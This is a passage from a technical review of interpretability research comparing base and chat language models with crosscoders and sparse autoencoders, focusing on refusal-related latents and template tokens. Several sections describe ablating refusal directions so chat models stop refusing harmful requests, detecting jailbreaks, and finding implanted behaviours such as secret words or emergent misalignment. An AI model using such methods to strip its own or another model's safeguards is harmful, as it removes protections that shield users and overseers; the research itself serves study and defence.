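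These results are preliminary, and most of the latents specific to one model had no obvious meaning. In later comparisons, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that such latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts (*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*). They explained that a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, a latent that serves only one model has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to justify its place.

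They reproduced the pattern in simulated data with 700 concepts and 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. To fix the problem, they made both models share about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents and applied a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to those. Once the shared latents had absorbed much of what the models had in common, most of the latents specific to one model became interpretable. When they compared a base model with a version trained to be helpful, many of these model-specific latents concerned chatbot behaviour or tool use.

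### Shared concepts that look chat-only

Minder and colleagues found a more serious problem. The L1 penalty can cause a concept that both models contain to be labeled chat-only. They describe two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, a concept is weaker in the base model than in the chat model, and the penalty shrinks the latent's base vector to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.8 in the base model, λ is 2, and the latent's activation is 1. A base vector of length n then adds (0.8 − n)² + 2n to the training loss. This rises from 0.64 at n = 0 to 1.6 at n = 0.8, so the best length is 0. For the chat model, the best length is 1. The crosscoder therefore gives the latent a Δ of 1, although the true strengths give 0.8. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

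In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into two latents. Suppose a concept is active on 100 tokens, of which 80 are the same in both models, 10 occur only in the chat model and 10 only in the base model. The most informative dictionary would have a shared latent for the 80 tokens and one latent for each group of 10. With vectors of length 1 and activations of 1, its penalty is 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 (in units of λ). But the penalty is also 180 for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are each active on 90 tokens. This pair reconstructs the activations equally well and uses two latents instead of three. The chat-only latent then looks like a product of chat training, even though the concept is the same in the base model on 80 of its 90 tokens.

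To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues test how well a latent's chat vector explains the base model's activations. They call the method latent scaling. For a latent with activation f and chat vector v, they find the multiple β that brings βfv as close as possible to the base activations x across many tokens:

β = Σ f(v · x) / (‖v‖² Σ f²)

They calculate the same quantity for the chat activations and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.8/2 = 0.4, which shows that the concept is also present in the base model, despite the label.

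The overall ratio doesn't show which of the two problems has occurred, so they also apply the method separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, the part it failed to reconstruct. Decoupling leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction, where another latent supplies it, while shrinkage leaves it in the error. They accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error.

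They propose training future crosscoders with BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, 100 per token on average in their main experiment, and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize the lengths of the vectors, so nothing pushes a weak base vector to zero. Decoupling also becomes wasteful. In the example with 100 tokens, the two-latent dictionary uses 180 activations, while the three-latent dictionary uses 100.

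BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model will be selected over a chat-specific latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so some real differences between the models may have no latent. When Minder and colleagues selected latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

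### How many latents are specific to the chat model?

In their main experiment, Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They fitted crosscoders with 73,728 latents to activations from layer 13 of 26, taken on 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of conversations. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models. In the table, "false" means latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6.

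| Model | Chat-only latents with the L1 penalty | Share of them that are false | Chat-only latents with BatchTopK | Share of them that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |

The L1 crosscoders therefore made chat training seem to add far more than it did. In Gemma, the false latents were also harder to interpret, which may account for some of the unexplained latents that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

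The count of 134 chat-only latents depends on an arbitrary cut-off of 0.9, and about 11,200 of the BatchTopK latents fall between the three categories, so it doesn't show exactly how many concepts chat training added to Gemma. Some of these in-between latents may be shared concepts that the chat model represents more strongly because its activations are larger overall. But among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, Minder and colleagues found 979 with ratios below 0.4 for both the reconstruction and the error, compared with only 201 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents. BatchTopK thus labels far fewer latents as chat-only but finds more that are largely specific to the chat model.

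### Adding the latents to the base model's activations

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model writes. To measure how much latents affect the output, Minder and colleagues ran the base model up to layer 13, altered its activations with a chosen set of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared this hybrid's next-token predictions with those of the unaltered chat model using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

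They did this for 512 conversations in which the chat model wrote the responses. Without any added latents, the divergence was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they scored as over full responses. This confirms the 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that base and chat models differ most at the start of a response.

A likely reason is that both models predict each token from the same preceding text. Once a response has begun with an apology or a numbered list, the base model can use that opening to predict the rest much as the chat model would. An average over full responses therefore understates how differently the two models would have begun.

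Using the chat model's vectors for all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so they capture a similar amount of the difference between the models, though they divide it among their latents differently.

The label matters when researchers want to know which latents are responsible. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence by 50%, and the other half by 6%. That first half makes up about 2% of the dictionary but achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction from using all the latents. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half, but ranking the latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as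 ranking by Δ did in BatchTopK.

The crosscoder left out a great deal. The researchers also tried keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding only what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the chat model. Over full responses, this error term reduced the divergence slightly more than all the latents had. Over the first nine tokens, it reduced the divergence less than half as much as the latents had. The crosscoder therefore describes the opening of a response much better than its continuation.

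The hybrid also contains the whole second half of a chat model, so it is closer to one than its name suggests. The percentages measure how much of the difference at layer 13 the latents account for. They don't measure refusals, any other particular behaviour, or how much of chat training the latents reproduce. The researchers left out the first token of the response, which often determines whether a model refuses, because including it would have given an unfair advantage to a later test on the template tokens.

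### Latents for refusals, false claims and the model itself

Minder and colleagues read examples of text that activated each of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents, guessed what the latent meant, and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. The table shows some of the latents they describe.

| What activates the latent | Peak activation on test prompts | Share of activations on template tokens |
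|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 for how to build a bomb; 0 for a remark about disliking French people | 27% |
| Stereotypes about groups of people | 48 for the remark about French people; 0 for the bomb | 32% |
| Questions about the model's own experiences | 57 for "When were you scared?"; 16 for "When are people scared?" | 28% |
| Requests for information the model can't access | 52 for the current price of gold; 0 for what determines the price | 39% |
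| Requests for detail | 82 for a detailed cake recipe; 0 for a one-sentence recipe | 93% |

The first two latents suggest that the chat model represents different reasons for refusing separately. The researchers tested this by adding each latent's chat vector to the activations for the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the latent for harmful instructions, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, added at five times the strength, it warned against reducing people to stereotypes before discussing cheese. In both cases the model then gave some information anyway. The latents influence how a response begins, but these two examples don't show that the model needs them to refuse.

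Another latent is active almost exclusively on template tokens after the model has refused. It responded to a refusal to insult Swiss people and, more weakly, to a refusal to say where Paris is. It therefore seems to indicate that the model refused, whatever the reason.

Two latents respond to false statements by the user, one with 16% of its activations on template tokens and the other with 48%. They seem to represent the same information at two stages, first at the user's words and then in the template. Reversing the first latent and measuring the second, as Yeo and colleagues did with harm and refusal latents, would show whether the second depends on the first.

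A model has to detect a false claim before it can correct it, so these latents could matter for sycophancy. But a model can detect an error without pointing it out, and none of the latents that Minder and colleagues list represents agreement or flattery. That may be because chat training mostly strengthens a tendency the base model already has, or because the relevant differences were too small or rare to produce a latent. The latent for questions about the model's own experiences is more clearly connected to the assistant persona, because ordinary documents rarely contain questions that ask an AI about, for example, a time it was scared.

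### Why many chat-only latents activate on template tokens

For 40% of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma, more than half of activations occurred on template tokens, even though these tokens make up a small part of most conversations. This fits the finding by Leong and colleagues that chat models gather safety information at template tokens, but the latents here also concern matters such as jokes, rewriting and answer length. The template tokens seem to hold much of the information the model needs about a request, including whether it is harmful.

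Minder and colleagues also tested how much these positions matter without using the crosscoder. They replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's only at the template tokens. The divergence fell to 0.507 over the first nine tokens and 0.239 over full responses, which was as good as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the selected latents.

The swap replaced all the template tokens, including those that come before the request and so contain no information about it. Part of the improvement may therefore come from information that a conversation has begun. Swapping only the post-instruction tokens would isolate the part that depends on the user's message.

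Some of the improvement may also come from repairing the base model's failure to process the format. Gemma's base model performed poorly with the official template in the 2024 refusal experiment, so almost any sensible replacement at these tokens might help. Some chat-only latents at these positions may likewise appear because the base model has nothing comparable there.

For the Llama models, Minder and colleagues replaced several of the special markers with ordinary tokens such as line breaks, because the markers' embeddings differed greatly between the models. Repeating the swap with these substitutes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

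An earlier crosscoder for the same Gemma models avoided the problem differently. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes labelling speakers simply as "User" and "Assistant", because the official template often broke the base model. The crosscoder's developers suspected that this might hide latents that depend on the template's special tokens. Minder and colleagues report that 265 of that crosscoder's 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% for their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest the missing template as one reason, although the smaller dictionary could also explain the difference.

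A latent that appeared under both formats would be better evidence of a real difference between the models than one that appeared only under the official template.

### A new concept or an old one in a new place

A crosscoder gives each latent one activation for both models, so it treats two representations as the same only if they are active on the same tokens. If a concept keeps its direction but becomes active on new tokens after chat training, the crosscoder needs a separate latent for those tokens, and that latent will look chat-only. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation, because the method cannot distinguish a new concept from an existing one that is active on new tokens.

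Their L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, in which the chat vector of the first and the base vector of the second had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never strongly active together. The two models seem to represent those concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

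Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw a related pattern in Anthropic's models. They found nearly equal numbers of latents specific to the base model and to the fine-tuned model, and both kinds often concerned chatbots. In their example, the base model represents an assistant's refusal, while the fine-tuned model represents much the same thing but also takes the user's request into account. A crosscoder might count this as one concept lost and another gained.

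The latent for harmful requests is probably the most important case. Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos's probes showed that base models already carry information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Chat training could have created a second representation of harm, or it could have made the existing one active at the template tokens and in more situations where a user asks for help. The chat-only label fits both possibilities. Researchers could compare the latent's chat vector with a harmfulness direction computed from the base model, then add the vector to the base model as it continues a plain-text transcript. If the base model began to refuse and cited harm as the reason, it could already use the concept before chat training.

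### Newer crosscoders and larger models

The main Gemma results come from one layer of a small model. Few of the larger comparisons concern chat training. Researchers have changed the method to find differences that an ordinary crosscoder tends to miss.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into latents for the first model, latents for the second and latents for both. A latent reserved for one model has a vector of exactly zero for the other model, so it cannot contribute to it. On simulated data with known answers, this method found more of the concepts unique to one model than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually with more false alarms. They choose the share of exclusive latents in advance (5% in the main experiments), so it can't be used to estimate how much two models differ.

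Jiralerspong and Bricken compared finished chat models from different developers, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. One latent in GPT-OSS controlled copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, although the model then mostly made the text up. Another latent made the model say that it was ChatGPT. The researchers had not expected to find the copyright latent, which is a good argument for comparing models without choosing a behaviour first.

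A difference between two chat models could come from their pretraining as easily as from their chat training. Most of the latents in the exclusive groups did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interpretable ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that "exclusive" describes a representation, not a concept, because the other model may represent the same concept differently. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, their method had a problem with mirror features, which earlier crosscoder research had also reported. It is therefore not yet a replacement for BatchTopK in studies of chat training.

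*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes from narrow fine-tuning, which are often too small or rare for an ordinary crosscoder to detect. For example, when Minder and colleagues compared Gemma's chat version with a version trained further on medical text, a BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents exclusive to the medical model. The same happened with a small reasoning model after additional reinforcement learning.

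Delta-Crosscoder adds a term to the training loss that rewards the dictionary for predicting the difference between the two activations:

‖(y − x) − Σ fⱼ(vⱼ − uⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only latents that are not reserved for shared concepts, so a small difference cannot disappear among the shared ones. Kassem and colleagues also have each model write responses to general prompts, then run both models on all the responses. This gives the dictionary many examples of text that only one of the models would write, even if the researchers don't know what the fine-tuning was about.

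The method was tested on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs, a secret word or emergent misalignment. It found latents that induced or suppressed these behaviours, and it outperformed other methods based on sparse autoencoders. The experiments usually started from a finished chat model, so they don't show what the method would find between a base model and its chat version. Chat training changes a model much more broadly, but an ordinary crosscoder may just as easily overlook some of its effects, such as a tendency to back down when a user objects.

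They also run a test that still needs to be done on the Gemma latents. They add each latent's vector to the model as it was before fine-tuning, to see whether that model already had the capability but did not normally express it.

Researchers could also follow a latent through training instead of comparing only the base and chat models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across snapshots of pretraining. Extending the snapshots through supervised fine-tuning and preference training would show whether a latent for harmful requests appears suddenly, or whether one from pretraining gradually becomes active at the template tokens. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead fit an ordinary sparse autoencoder to the model before fine-tuning, then train the dictionary further to see how its latents change.

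## Feature dictionaries trained on base models or on web text

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run the language model on hundreds of millions of tokens and fit a separate dictionary of latents for each layer. Many chat models can share one base model, so reusing the base model's dictionary for its chat versions would save a lot of work. Whether the dictionary works for them depends on which model's activations the researchers collected and what text they ran the model on, two choices that are easy to confuse.

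### Reusing a base model's dictionary

A 2024 study tested whether dictionaries trained on base models also work on chat models, using three pairs of models: Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 1 2B. For each pair, the researchers trained one dictionary on the base model and one on the chat model, both at a middle layer and on text from the Pile. They then replaced the chat model's activations at that layer with the base dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model's next-token predictions became.

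In Mistral and Qwen, the base model's dictionary did almost as well as the chat model's own, although in Mistral it used more latents per token. It failed in Gemma 1. Chat training had changed Gemma's weights more than usual, which probably explains why. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports a similar contrast for models fine-tuned on mathematics and code. Activations in a mathematics version of Mistral 7B had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the base model's, and the base dictionary still worked reasonably well. For a Python version of Gemma 1 2B, the similarity was 0.67 and the dictionary performed much worse. The Gemma version had already gone through chat training, so it was also further from its base model.

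Even in Mistral and Qwen, the dictionaries could not reconstruct a small number of extremely large activations from the other model. These were less than 1% of all activations and came mostly from the start-of-text marker, line breaks and other early tokens. The researchers left them out of the main tests because reconstructing a few of them badly caused errors at later tokens. They repaired the Mistral dictionary by training it on 5 million more tokens, whereas a new one required 800 million. The repaired dictionary was about as good as one trained from scratch, even with the large activations included. But the 5 million tokens also came from the Pile, so the repair adapted the dictionary to the chat model and not to conversations.

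The study included one small test on conversations, using about 50 instructions and Mistral's replies. Both dictionaries reconstructed these less well than text from the Pile, and the base model's dictionary again performed much like the chat model's. Changing the text therefore seemed to affect reconstruction more than changing the model.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *Feature Drift*. They trained dictionaries on two billion tokens of web text for six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Giving the base models conversations instead of web text raised the share of variance that the dictionaries failed to explain by about 5%. Switching to the chat models added only another 2% to 3%. Qwen's dictionaries lost very little explained variance in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations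 in Qwen's pretraining data.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) extends the result to Dream 7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base and chat versions worked almost equally well in the chat version, except at the deepest layer. Across most of the models tested, then, base dictionaries reconstruct a chat model's activations well on average.

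### How a good average can hide a missing mechanism

One common score for a dictionary compares the language model's prediction loss when it runs on its original activations, on the dictionary's reconstructions of them, and on zeros in their place.

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

In the 2024 test on Mistral's chat version, the loss was 1.70 originally and 10.37 with a whole layer set to zero. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.05 would therefore score 96%, even though an increase of 0.35 means that the model typically gives the correct next token only about 70% of its former probability. Most reconstructions score well because setting a whole layer to zero does so much more damage.

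Averaging over tokens makes the score even less informative about rare behaviours. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful, and that a request and its answer together take up 500 tokens, five of which are post-instruction tokens. The post-instruction tokens of harmful requests then make up 0.01% of the text. If a dictionary failed to explain half of the variance at those tokens and was perfect everywhere else, its average would fall by only 0.005 percentage points. (These numbers are invented, but in web text the share would be smaller still.)

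A dictionary can also reconstruct an activation accurately without making it readable. If it has no latent for the end of a harmful request, it may approximate one by adding up dozens of loosely related latents. The sum then contains the information, but nobody inspecting the latents one by one would recognise it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which reports on classifiers built from latents, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is.

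### Looking for refusal in two dictionaries

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) chose the refusal direction as something a good dictionary for a chat model should contain. They trained two dictionaries on layer 13 of 24 in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and on 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains real conversations with chatbots. The two dictionaries had similar scores on the usual measures when tested on conversations.

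| Training text | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 57 | 96.2% | 81.2% |
| The Pile | 75 | 95.1% | 75.4% |

They then computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, at the last token of the prompt. They did this once with the original activations and once with each dictionary's reconstructions. A reconstruction is a weighted sum of latent directions, so the reconstructed refusal direction is one too:

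r′ = Σ cⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of latent j, and cⱼ is its mean activation on harmful instructions minus its mean activation on harmless ones. Kissane and colleagues ranked the latents by the size of cⱼ, kept the top k, and refitted their weights to match the original refusal direction as closely as possible. They needed more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary to match it better than a single latent from the chat-data dictionary did.

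The most important latents in the chat-data dictionary were also easier to interpret. The top three were all active on template tokens, two after harmful requests and one after harmless ones. In the web-text dictionary, the top latent was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the second on line breaks in text about chemistry.

The web-text latent with the direction most similar to refusal responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". It seems to detect mentions of harm rather than a user's harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found a similar division, with harmfulness represented at the tokens of the user's message and refusal at those of the chat template. The web-text dictionary had a latent for harmfulness, which also occurs in documents.

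Kissane and colleagues tested whether the latents affected behaviour by ablating the best one from each dictionary while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Ablating the chat-data latent prevented more refusals than ablating the web-text latent, and slightly more than ablating the refusal direction. They counted refusals and checked some of the answers by eye, but did not measure how harmful the answers were or whether the model's other abilities suffered.

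### Separating the text from the model

Kissane and colleagues wrapped every document from the Pile in Qwen's chat template, as though a user had sent it as a message. The web-text dictionary was therefore trained on template tokens, so a lack of them alone does not explain its failure. In its training data, however, the end-of-turn marker and the assistant header followed text such as a web page or a piece of code, and rarely a harmful request.

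Two more dictionaries, trained on the Qwen base model, used the same two collections of text and the same template. For reconstructing the chat model's refusal direction, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The dictionary trained on the base model with conversations did better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and its best single latent was also closer to the refusal direction.

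This control is relevant to all three reasons why a study of a base model might miss a mechanism. The dictionary fitted to the activations of Qwen's base model contained a latent close to the chat model's refusal direction, which we would not expect if the base weights computed nothing like refusal. This is evidence that the base model already has something for chat training to build on. It fits the 2024 refusal experiment, in which ablating the chat model's direction almost eliminated refusals in the same base model.

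Qwen is a favourable case, however, because its base model may have learned from conversations. A dictionary trained on a base model such as Llama 3, whose template markers are untrained, might be much less useful. Kissane and colleagues cite McGrath's report that, for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries worked less well in chat applications if they were trained on either a non-chat dataset or a non-chat model.

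The wrapped documents contained template tokens, so the absence of these tokens can't explain the failure either. But the template token positions still matter, because the best refusal latents were active there. Web pages are also usually longer than chat messages, so the wrapped web text probably contained fewer template tokens per million tokens than the conversations did. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of this shortage from the effect of having few harmful requests. Cutting the documents to the length of chat messages before wrapping them would help separate the two.

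The best explanation for the results is that the behaviour is rare in the dictionary's training text. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions were too rare in the web text to get their own latent, whereas text that refers to harm is more common. They also trained a dictionary on 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the replies. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary, which was trained on 400 million tokens.

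A much wider dictionary might represent rare concepts even if it is trained only on documents. Wang and colleagues used a GPT-4o dictionary with about 64 times as many latents as Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries, but the personas they found are common in documents, unlike harmful requests at the end of a user's turn. Kissane and colleagues studied only one small model and trained each dictionary once, so their result needs to be repeated in larger models and with wider dictionaries.

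### Are the chat model's features old ones in new places?

Galichin and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the transfer of dictionaries. They propose that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift, and that it recombines old concepts instead of creating new ones. Others had explained the transfer by the similarity between the two models' activations. To test that explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran base and chat models on the same web text and selected tokens at which the base activation x and the chat activation y had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of the tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated

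explained ratio = ‖y − ŷ‖² / ‖y − x‖²

where ŷ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of y. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because of how the tokens were selected. If x and y have the same length, then ‖y − x‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)‖y‖², so a cosine below 0.9 guarantees a squared distance of more than 0.2‖y‖². Any dictionary whose squared error is smaller than that will have a ratio below 1. The test shows that the base dictionary still works where the models differ, but not that it captures everything chat training changed.

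At the tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, the latents active in both models made up 0.1 to 0.5 of all those active in either. Each model had 100 active latents, so about 18 to 67 were shared. The models therefore activated substantially different latents on identical text, as feature drift predicts, although some difference was inevitable at tokens with such dissimilar activations.

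For refusal, Galichin and colleagues used a web-text dictionary from the base version of Gemma 2 2B. They looked for latents that were more active on harmful than on harmless instructions, first in the chat model and then in the base model. For each model, they combined the top latents to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The table shows the cosine similarity between each combination and that direction.

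| Number of latents | Chosen from the chat model's activations | Chosen from the base model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only five latents were in both lists of 64. The chat model therefore responded to harmful instructions with mostly different entries from the same base dictionary.

They next ablated the combined direction from the chat model while it answered 100 harmful requests. With 64 latents chosen from the chat model, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%, the same as with the original refusal direction. With latents chosen from the base model, it fell only to about 70%. Adding the direction built from the chat model's latents made the chat model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, while adding the one built from the base model's latents made it refuse fewer than 5%.

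These tests are good evidence that a direction built from base-model latents can control refusal in the chat model, but weaker evidence that chat training created no new concepts. A cosine similarity of 0.51 means the latents account for 0.51², or about 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length. The similarity is well above chance, since 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically reach only about 0.17. But the remaining 74% could contain something that the base dictionary has no latent for.

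Joad and colleagues found that quite dissimilar directions can control refusal, so the success of the ablation doesn't settle the matter. Galichin and colleagues also gave the chat model its official template but gave the base model only the instruction followed by a line break. Some of the apparent drift may therefore come from reading activations at a different token. Running the chat model on the plain format as well would show how much.

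A base-model dictionary is also biased towards finding concepts the base model already had. It has no latent for anything that only the chat model represents, so it describes new content as a mixture of old latents plus an error. A crosscoder has the opposite bias, because it labels an old concept as chat-only if that concept becomes active on new tokens. Neither method alone can show how much of a chat model is new.

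Kissane and colleagues' results suggest a more informative version of the experiment. The 64 latents in Gemma may stand in for a single latent that the dictionary didn't learn because web text contains too few harmful requests. Researchers could train a dictionary on the Gemma base model using conversations, look for a single latent close to the refusal direction, and check when it is active in each model. If it were active in the base model during a plain-text transcript, that would be much stronger evidence that the base model already had the concept than a sum of 64 latents is.

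### What current dictionaries contain

Many dictionaries in use today are still trained on base models or on web text. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a large public collection from Qwen's developers, covers seven models, six of them base models. The developers trained all the dictionaries on their own pretraining data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen 3, which it describes as more representative of real-world use, but the dictionaries were trained on educational web pages. The dictionaries in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) are for three chat models and were also trained on web text. Kissane and colleagues' results suggest that dictionaries trained on such text could lack clear latents for refusal, even when they are fitted to chat models.

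Researchers also commonly leave out some tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that three major collections exclude padding tokens and those marking the start and end of a text. *Qwen-Scope* instead filters out extremely large activations, most of which come from the first token. Without these exclusions, a few huge values could dominate training. The exclusions don't target turn markers, but a filter based on size alone could also remove any with large enough activations.

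Researchers who train dictionaries on conversations can still miss relevant latents if they ignore the template. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains dictionaries on conversations to compare methods of preference training, but excludes special tokens and early template positions from its search for relevant latents, to avoid those that respond only to the format. This rule could also exclude latents like the best ones Kissane and colleagues found, which were active on control tokens after harmful requests.

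How researchers feed in the conversations may also matter. Li and colleagues' method processes each conversation separately. They compared it with two methods that join texts into blocks, one using pretraining data and the other using the same conversations. In the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the latents from separate conversations met their standard for high quality, compared with 7.0% from blocks of pretraining data and 10.2% from blocks of conversations. They argue that in a joined block, the model attends to unrelated earlier text, which adds noise to the activations. Each dictionary was trained on only 41 million tokens, a tenth of what Kissane and colleagues used, so the difference might shrink with longer training.

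Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release included dictionaries for a chat model, but the team had trained them on pretraining text formatted as user messages, much like the wrapped Pile. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the company tested whether adding real conversations would make the dictionaries more useful for detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal). They tested the detectors on kinds of jailbreak that had not appeared in training.

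A linear probe on the original activations had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single latent from the original dictionary were much worse, and training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Detectors that combined several latents came close to the probe on familiar prompts but generalised less well to unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions were also missing information. A probe trained on them lost 0.048 in AUROC on unfamiliar prompts with the original dictionary, and still lost 0.039 after the further training.

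These results show that better training text is not always enough. The researchers used a chat model, its proper template and real conversations, and the dictionary still failed to isolate harmful intent, which a simple probe could detect. Adding the harmful and harmless prompts from the detection task to the dictionary's training text made no clear difference either. This should have helped if the only problem were that such prompts are rare in the training text, although Smith and colleagues caution that their measurements were noisy. They also note that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, in which case even an ideal dictionary would have no single latent for it. After these and other disappointing results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

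The experiment is also evidence that template tokens matter. A detector that used only the end-of-turn marker after the request did about as well as one that used the strongest signal from anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harm at that marker.

Training a new dictionary entirely on conversations was no better than adapting an existing one. The paper therefore recommends starting with a dictionary trained on pretraining text and training it further on some conversations, which takes less compute.

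The company followed this advice in its next release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each chat model, they started from the base model's dictionaries and trained them further on user prompts from two public collections, together with the chat model's own replies. Every dictionary for a base model has a counterpart for the chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

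With these pairs, a researcher can follow a latent from the base model to the chat model, because the second dictionary starts as a copy of the first. The further training can change what a latent represents, so the researcher would have to check that it still represents the same thing. The latents that changed most would be natural places to look for the effects of chat training.

The published evaluations don't test this. Unless they state otherwise, McDougall and colleagues measure performance on pretraining text, where refusals are rare and turn markers even rarer. A better test for the chat dictionaries would repeat Kissane and colleagues' experiment, counting how many latents from each dictionary in a pair are needed to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. If it took dozens from the base model's dictionary and one from its adapted counterpart, the added conversations would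 have supplied data missing from the web text.
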